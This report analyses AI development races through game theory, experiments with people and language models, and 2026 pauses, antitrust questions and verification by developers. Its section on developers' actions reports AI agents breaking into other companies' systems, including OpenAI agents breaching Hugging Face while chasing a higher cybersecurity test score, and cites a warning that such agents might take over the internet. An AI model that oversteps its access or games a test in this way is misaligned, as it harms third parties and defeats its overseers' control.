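A firm that slows from speed 1 to speed g gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. If its rival slows down too, it regains (1 − g)β. Two firms that pace together therefore each give up (1 − g)(α − β) and avoid the hazard, so they prefer pacing to racing when

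λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The other important cutoff is (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up by slowing down when its rival's speed doesn't change. If λ is higher than this, a firm prefers to pace whenever its own choice decides whether there is any danger. If the hazard varies with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from a level start worth the same.

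With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table shows what each firm earns, per unit of its current profit, from different combinations of speeds if both start level with safety, r = 3 and the hazard is constant. The first four numbers in each row are for the case where the firms choose their speeds once and for all, and the last column is for the case where they can react.

| Hazard λ | Race alone (T) | Both pace (R) | Both race (P) | Pace alone (S) | Game if speeds are fixed | If firms can react |
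|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock | Racing is an equilibrium, permanent pacing is not |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 | Stag hunt | Pacing is an equilibrium, always racing is not |

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer racing, which yields 0.43, to permanent pacing, which yields 0.40. Each can secure at least 0.43 by racing, whatever its rival does, so no threat could hold them to permanent pacing. Racing at this hazard eventually ends in disaster, with an even chance that it does so within 2.3 units of time. The firms accept this because they discount the future and lose only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms considered any of society's losses. Better monitoring would make no difference,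 because neither firm wants an agreement to pace.

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer pacing, and they can sustain it with grim trigger, which punishes any speed-up with permanent racing. Since the rival responds at once, a firm that speeds up gets only the payoff from mutual racing, 0.34. But always racing is also an equilibrium. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and then both race. The leader gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing throughout. When the hazard is 1.5, slowing down in this way gives the leader 0.307 instead of 0.286. Always racing therefore stops being an equilibrium above the upper cutoff, whereas mutual defection is an equilibrium in an ordinary stag hunt.

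Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 is high enough to rule out permanent racing. Faster safety work is less certain to rule out permanent racing if the hazard grows with the distance from safety, because it then also makes racing less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case permanent racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

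The firms' starting point also matters. If their capabilities already exceed the level of safety, they must pause and live with the danger until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would pause only if the wait were shorter than about 0.12 units of time. With a longer wait, racing is worth more to them.

The unit of time in these examples is arbitrary. If r = 3 corresponds to discounting at 20 per cent a year, one unit is 15 years, a hazard of 0.9 is 6 per cent a year, and the firms would wait a little under two years.

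Even when the firms cooperate, the course that suits them is not always the safest. If the hazard is intermediate and r + λ is less than α, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development above the level of safety. Both firms get a higher payoff from this than from pacing.

### Capabilities that rivals can't see

AI developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know at once that a developer has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a new capability becomes visible, and starts to generate profit and risk, only after a fixed lag L. A developer that secretly races can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. Unlike the detection delays discussed earlier, this lag gives the defecting developer an advantage that lasts after its rival starts to punish it.

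With a constant hazard of 0.9, the value of racing secretly is

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

Without a lag, this payoff equals 0.345, the payoff when both firms race. As the lag grows, it approaches 0.417, the payoff from racing alone against a rival that never responds. It passes 0.40, the payoff from pacing, when L is about 0.61. With a longer lag, pacing is not an equilibrium, although both firms still prefer it to both racing. They then face the same prisoner's dilemma as they would if their speeds were fixed.

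| Hazard λ | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

This result is sensitive to how strongly profits respond to capability. On the scale above, a lag of 0.61 is about nine years, which would make ordinary release schedules harmless. But suppose that firms discount at 20 per cent a year, the hazard is 10 per cent a year, α is 2 a year and β is 1.9, so that a lead is worth far more than shared progress. With g still at 1/2, pacing then fails if the lag is longer than about four months. Nobody has measured α and β for real AI developers, so the model can't be used to determine how long a lag is too long. It does give a reason to expect that outside evaluators who track a developer's internal models would make pacing easier to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, except when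 the hazard is so low that the firms prefer to race.

### Stopping for good

In the pacing model, the possibility of speeding up again deters defection. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), from two months earlier, instead assumes that a firm develops at full speed until it stops and can never restart. In its model, the danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

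If each firm immediately sees the other stop, and both know that they are rational, every equilibrium ends the race no later than the point where the hazard first matches the growth in profit a firm would get by continuing alone. At that point, a firm whose rival had stopped would choose to stop too. Either firm can therefore stop first, confident that the other will follow, so backward induction leads to cooperation instead of defection.

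This confidence is weaker when a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with r = 0.1, a constant hazard of 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Stopping together is worth 10 to each firm per unit of current profit, and racing forever is worth 1.18, so the game is far from a deadlock. But if the average delay is more than 15 units of time, never stopping is also an equilibrium.

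They then suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. In the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, a small suspicion of this general kind helped cooperation, because the suspected type was a cooperator. Here the suspicion is that the rival will never cooperate. A firm that stops alone against such a rival gets 0.74, less than the 1.18 from racing on. The results fall into three zones according to how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

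- With low trust, every equilibrium has both firms racing until disaster.
- With intermediate trust, rational firms can stop immediately, but racing for ever is also an equilibrium.
- With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first, and the chance that two rational firms race for ever shrinks rapidly as trust increases.

The boundaries depend on how quickly firms detect a stop. A firm would stop only if its rival is likely enough to be rational. The table gives the minimum probability for joining a simultaneous stop and for stopping first.

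| Average detection delay | To stop together | To stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 8% |

Faster detection makes a firm more willing to stop first because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes a firm less willing to join a simultaneous stop, because the firm loses less by racing on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. With an average delay of 4, confirming first gives a payoff of 4.1 against a rational rival, compared with 10 for stopping at once. With an average delay of 1, confirming first gives 6.9.

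Suppose each firm thinks the other is 8.3 per cent likely to be rational. They can stop together when the detection delay is 4, but at a delay of 2 every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At a delay of 0.5, one of them is willing to stop first. With these numbers, better detection prevents the firms from stopping only when trust, the probability each assigns to the other being rational, is between about 7 and 12 per cent. The finding is therefore a reason for caution about partial improvements in transparency, not a general case against transparency. This range is so low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

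The benefit of stopping also depends on whether it removes the danger. In a variant of the model, the danger stays at the highest level it has reached even after both firms stop, so stopping prevents only further increases in risk. A uniformly higher hazard then prolongs the race, because the firms already expect to lose most of their future profits and have less to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this effect "nothing left to lose". In their pacing model, by contrast, a higher hazard favours restraint, because firms can remove the danger by waiting for safety to catch up.

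### Could a moratorium serve a state's own interests?

Roussel and colleagues study the same problem for two states that could develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make development as safe as possible. Winning safely is worth 1, and the loser's payoff depends on the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is a loss of C for both states, and C can be greater than 1. The states may differ in capability and be unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence.

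Depending on these values, the states are in one of four situations. If C is low enough, the only stable outcome is a race, which Roussel and colleagues call preemption. This category includes the prisoner's dilemma and is most common when the states are nearly level. If C is higher, they face a trust problem like a stag hunt. If C is higher still, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. In the remaining case, the leading state pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the weaker one races in the hope of overtaking it. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

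The result that a state might pause even when its rival races is more optimistic than the table at the start of this section allows. In that table, a developer whose rival races faces the whole danger anyway, so it gains nothing by holding back. This changes if a developer's own restraint lowers the risk. If d were the loss from one racer and 2d the loss from two, holding back would be dominant once d exceeded 4. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leading state's pause can similarly lower the risk, since the state may still win and would then do so safely.

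The models therefore disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions:

- Fudenberg and Koh's firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, so a modest hazard leaves them in a deadlock. The states in the moratorium model can lose more than they could ever win.
- Static models predict a race more readily because nobody can respond to a rival. With the same payoffs, firms that see and answer each other's moves can sustain pacing.
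- Models in which the winner takes everything favour preemption. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum have questioned whether winning would bring such a decisive advantage.
- Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could deter a race by threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres. If the threat is credible, it lowers the payoff from racing alone, much as a penalty would.

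Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly believe that a loss of control would be very costly. They cite open letters from researchers and public opinion polls. This is indirect evidence at best, since C in their model is a government's own estimate, and a government may weigh the danger differently from its citizens. The 15 per cent risk is an assumption based on surveys whose answers vary widely. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that even a moratorium that served both states' interests might fail if neither could verify that the other was complying.

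### A race game played by people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple AI race. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

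Players also earned a small number of points each round: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and 2.4 for a lone Unsafe player and 0.6 for the other. By themselves, these payoffs form a deadlock. But at the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

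Over a game of average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe earn 68 each if the risk of a setback is ignored, and 68(1 − m) if it is included, where m is the maximum risk. Mutual safety is therefore better for both when m exceeds about 13 per cent. The table compares players who make the same choice in every round, and also shows how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round onwards.

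| Maximum risk | Unsafe against Safe (T) | Both Safe (R) | Both Unsafe (P) | Safe against Unsafe (S) | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | 64% |
| **60%** | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| **90%** | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt | 56% |

On these totals, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 per cent, and none of the three versions falls in that range. Against a player who always chooses Safe, someone who chooses Unsafe once and then copies the other player wins by half a step with very little risk, so always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium when such strategies are allowed. When Fernández Domingos and Han allow the unconditional strategies and two that copy the other player, Unsafe play is the equilibrium at maximum risks of 10 and 60 per cent, and tit for tat is the only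 equilibrium at 90 per cent.

The participants chose Unsafe about equally often at 60 and 90 per cent, contrary to the researchers' main prediction. Their willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, didn't predict who would choose Unsafe. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common at 10 per cent, but the researchers added that version later, and the difference was not statistically significant in their main analysis.

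Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was reciprocity. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe roughly doubled if the other player had just chosen it, which resembles the widespread use of tit for tat in ordinary repeated dilemmas. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After a participant had chosen Unsafe, the pattern weakened or reversed. All pairs competed under the same rules, so the experiment also can't show how people would have behaved without a rival.

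A larger problem for applying the results to AI is that the setback affects only the player who suffers it, and the loser of the race is never at risk. At 90 per cent, it can be safer to finish half a step behind than to win. In the theoretical models, one developer's disaster ruins everyone, so rivals have a common interest in slowing down. The experiment does not test how people respond to such a shared risk, only how they trade speed against a private one.

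### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, compares how seven language models and the human participants played the first five rounds of this game. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

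GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but very different play can produce similar averages. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among the human participants. Three mostly safe patterns accounted for 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games, and every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two patterns that began with both players choosing Safe. The other player's last move was the best predictor of Unsafe choices for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap in the race was the best predictor for GPT-5-nano.

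In races with three to five players, adding a sentence to the prompt about the company executive's attitude to risk could reverse how a model responded to its position. Without it, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the prompt described a very risk-tolerant executive, the model chose Unsafe more often in every position, and more when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). These exploratory results come from particular models and prompts, so they are poor evidence of how AI systems in general would behave in a race.

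It is also unclear how well models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail with Qwen2.5-7B, which is much smaller than the most capable models in the comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time. In another test, they replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with P and Q and changed the story around the game. The story affected the model's choices when P stood for "safe" but not when Q did, although the incentives were identical. A model can therefore produce a plausible series of safe or unsafe moves without weighing the risk against the prize.

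## What AI developers and governments have done

AI developers have long said they would slow down if their rivals did. In the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke into other companies' systems, some slowed down without waiting for others. Developers' behavior since then is a rough test of the claim that they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### From promises to pauses

OpenAI's charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, contains an early promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all developers to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains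 that no developer could be confident the others would follow.

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a pause if everyone paused. In February Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause alone. In June it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would only change who led, and that letting less careful developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

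In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google that the companies disclosed between July and September.

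In late July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

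OpenAI then slowed further. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and on 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier work that summer.

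*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposed three steps. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported the essay. El Cronista's *La iniciativa de seguridad de los líderes de IA provoca divisiones internas* reports that the promises surprised staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that some feared giving outsiders so much access would put the companies' technology at risk.

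### What governments did

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His administration had nevertheless slowed some developers. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These delays don't show what the companies would have done without government intervention.

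In late September, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a government dialogue with China and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A few days later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

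### What happened to the pledges

Anthropic largely kept its pledge to give outside evaluators employee-like access, after some hard bargaining. In mid-October it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes what both companies have done but considers it less than the full access they promised.

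On 30 November, Anthropic announced it had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident caused the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to areas such as security and monitoring.

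A few hours later, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers accept limits on how far AI may surpass people and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

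The table compares the main steps by the features that matter in a repeated game.

| Step | Depends on rivals? | How a breach would come to light | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's June offer to pause** | Yes | No system for this exists yet | Others could resume |
| **OpenAI's pauses** | No | A leak or a later release | Nothing specified |
| **METR's access to Anthropic** | No | METR could say so publicly | Bad publicity |
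| **White House accord** | Six companies signed together | Outside auditors | No legal penalty |
| **Anthropic's training delay** | No | A leak, METR or a later release | Nothing specified |
| **OpenAI's proposed limits** | Yes | Shared measures of capability | Nothing specified |

If a developer paused training and then secretly resumed, a rival might not find out until a new model appeared months later. Evaluators inside the developer could shorten that delay considerably.

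None of these steps binds everyone who could race. The accord leaves out the Chinese developers, several of which publish their models for anyone to download and modify. The hotline involves China, but it is a channel for reporting incidents and doesn't limit the models either country trains.

### Whether a dilemma fits the record

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage of it. In a strict dilemma played once, that assurance wouldn't be enough. If Anthropic meant its June offer, either it prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, as in a stag hunt, or it expects its rivals to start racing again if it cheats, as in a repeated dilemma. But Anthropic also risked little by making the offer while nobody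 could verify a pause.

The pauses are better evidence because a developer in a strict dilemma loses by holding back, whatever its rivals do. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI's pauses refute that claim for stops of a few weeks and for parts of a company's work. No leading developer has stopped alone for long enough to test it further.

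In a repeated game, a developer might pause to invite its rivals to cooperate, much as tit for tat opens with cooperation. OpenAI has cited the cost of its September pause in arguing for common standards, which fits this reading. However, it tied its pauses to its own security work, not to what its rivals did next.

A simpler explanation is that racing had become dangerous for the company itself. Suppose a developer that races expects to lose c points from its own systems getting out of control, and nobody else shares the loss. With the usual payoffs, racing yields 5 − c if the rival holds back and 1 − c if the rival races, while holding back still yields 3 or 0 respectively. If c is 1.5, a developer that expects its rival to race does better by holding back, which yields 0 instead of −0.5. If c is above 2, holding back is better whatever the rival does. A disaster that ruined both developers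 no matter who caused it would not have this effect.

A leader can also pause because it expects to stay ahead, as in one situation Roussel and colleagues describe. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) considers Anthropic the leader in the race. If he is right, Anthropic risked less by waiting six weeks than a company in third place would have.

The pauses alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. A single counterexample disproves the claim that nobody will slow down alone, but a company's choice shows only which option it preferred given what it believed at the time, not the four payoffs.

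It is unclear whether the companies were cooperating in the game's sense, because a company can pause one training run while its overall pace increases. They also kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models in November. OpenAI also released new models that month, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

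### Why they might have slowed down

Fear of their own systems, as an explanation for why developers slow down, fits OpenAI's conduct best. Its first pause followed directly from the Hugging Face incident, and it said in August that developing and testing more capable models internally was becoming riskier. Amodei also cited the incident in September, warning that a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. But fear doesn't affect every company equally. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's decision to speed up, in the same month that Meta disclosed a break-in by its own model.

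Liability could have the same effect as a fine for racing, because a company whose agents break into other companies' systems may have to pay for the damage. There is little direct evidence that liability caused the pauses. Both companies attributed their decisions to safety and security, though a company worried about lawsuits would have good reason not to say so.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, a reputation for caution helps a company hire, and the company gets some of that benefit whether or not its rivals are also cautious. Reputation can also hurt a company that seems careless. Two Anthropic researchers resigned with public warnings in the weeks before the September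 essay.

Companies may also have expected regulation. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. The Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, so a strict law is unlikely to pass soon without Trump's agreement. A company that expects such a law eventually still has a reason to adopt the rules early and to influence their content. Amodei's November essay set out five principles for such a law, and Anthropic had already started to follow parts of them.

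Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic disclosed the training delay in its prospectus on 26 October, listed its shares on 19 November and publicised the delay eleven days later. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, although index funds also had to buy them because the company was joining a major index. The timing may explain the publicity better than it explains the delay. The prospectus presented the delay as a risk to investors, and a false statement in it could have had legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The market doesn't always reward caution. AI stocks fell after the September essay, and Altman said at the time that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing.

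Several of these motives probably operated at once. Most of them changed the game by lowering the payoff from racing or raising the payoff from holding back. A pause that depends on them may end when they weaken, for example when a company believes it has fixed its security.

### Objections to slowing down together

The most obvious objection to pacing is that people lose the benefits of faster progress. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He answers that pacing slows development without stopping it, and that models are now capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them in the extra time. He thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that companies move resources from the riskiest research towards spreading the benefits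 of existing AI. They remain unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm.

Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is likely to end badly, but sees no reason to let the industry police itself, least of all the company in the lead. An agreement among today's leaders could also shut out newcomers, much as a cartel protects its members at its customers' expense. Amodei accepts that self-regulation is not enough and wants a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties could block unsafe models. If a government sets the limits, the companies no longer control them, but large companies can still lobby for rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to meet.

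Others worry that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei shares this concern, so he calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his proposal to combine pacing with restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft. He estimates that the American lead is no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so the US could delay by six weeks and stay ahead, but not by several years. Wiblin adds that the Chinese government may already be able to steal American models. If it can, racing ahead without better security also speeds up China's AI development.

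But the restrictions make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". A Chinese official who believes this would see the invitation to pace as part of the competition and have little reason to accept it.

Some critics think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In their view, slowing down would delay a system that people can't control but not prevent it. A ban would also need other countries to cooperate, and would face the same verification problem.

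### Antitrust law

American law makes it easier for AI developers to pause development alone than together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so it does not cover a developer that pauses on its own. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause would look much like one.

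The risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on similar models when one fails a test. The table lists the proposal's four versions, with Felstead's assessment of the first three and of legally required pauses in general.

| Version | Antitrust risk |
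|---|---|
| **Each developer decides for itself under public pressure** | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Developers agree to pause under set conditions** | High, and possibly illegal whatever the reason |
| **Each developer hires the same auditor, who triggers pauses** | Lower, but still resembles a joint restriction |
| **The law requires pauses** | Largely disappears |

Courts might not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competition on price would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the industry, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that chance against years of litigation and triple damages.

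Commitment, monitoring and consequences for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but an antitrust prosecutor could also use them to prove an agreement. An unconditional pause is legally safer but gives rivals no reason to join. Developers might be able to avoid this problem by each adjusting their pace in response to the others' published evaluations, much as sellers do in tacit collusion. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions ask them to protect cooperation on safety. Felstead favours a narrow exception, with conditions to prevent companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

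### How far verification has got

Embedded evaluators are the most advanced form of verification so far. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Evaluators can tell rivals things that are hard to learn from outside. METR, for example, used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. But Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and does not let even METR see the details of its models' architecture. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish.

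UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. How useful such access is for pacing depends on several companies granting it on similar terms. A company that grants access alone shows its rivals that it is holding back but learns nothing about them in return.

Developers also need a common measure of how capable their models are, or they can't tell when someone has exceeded a limit. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. OpenAI has published its own figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

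Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Its proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

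Anthropic has adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Compliance would be particularly hard to check from outside. Safety and security research are exempt, and the company decides which kind a project is. Amodei wants Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Enforcing that would require inspectors who can tell the two kinds of research apart.

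Verification between countries is at an even earlier stage. The signatories of the July statement wrote that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow all frontier AI development, and Fist and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on technology for verifying compliance with agreements between parties that distrust each other. Until such technology exists, neither the United States nor China can count on detecting a secret training run before its results appear.
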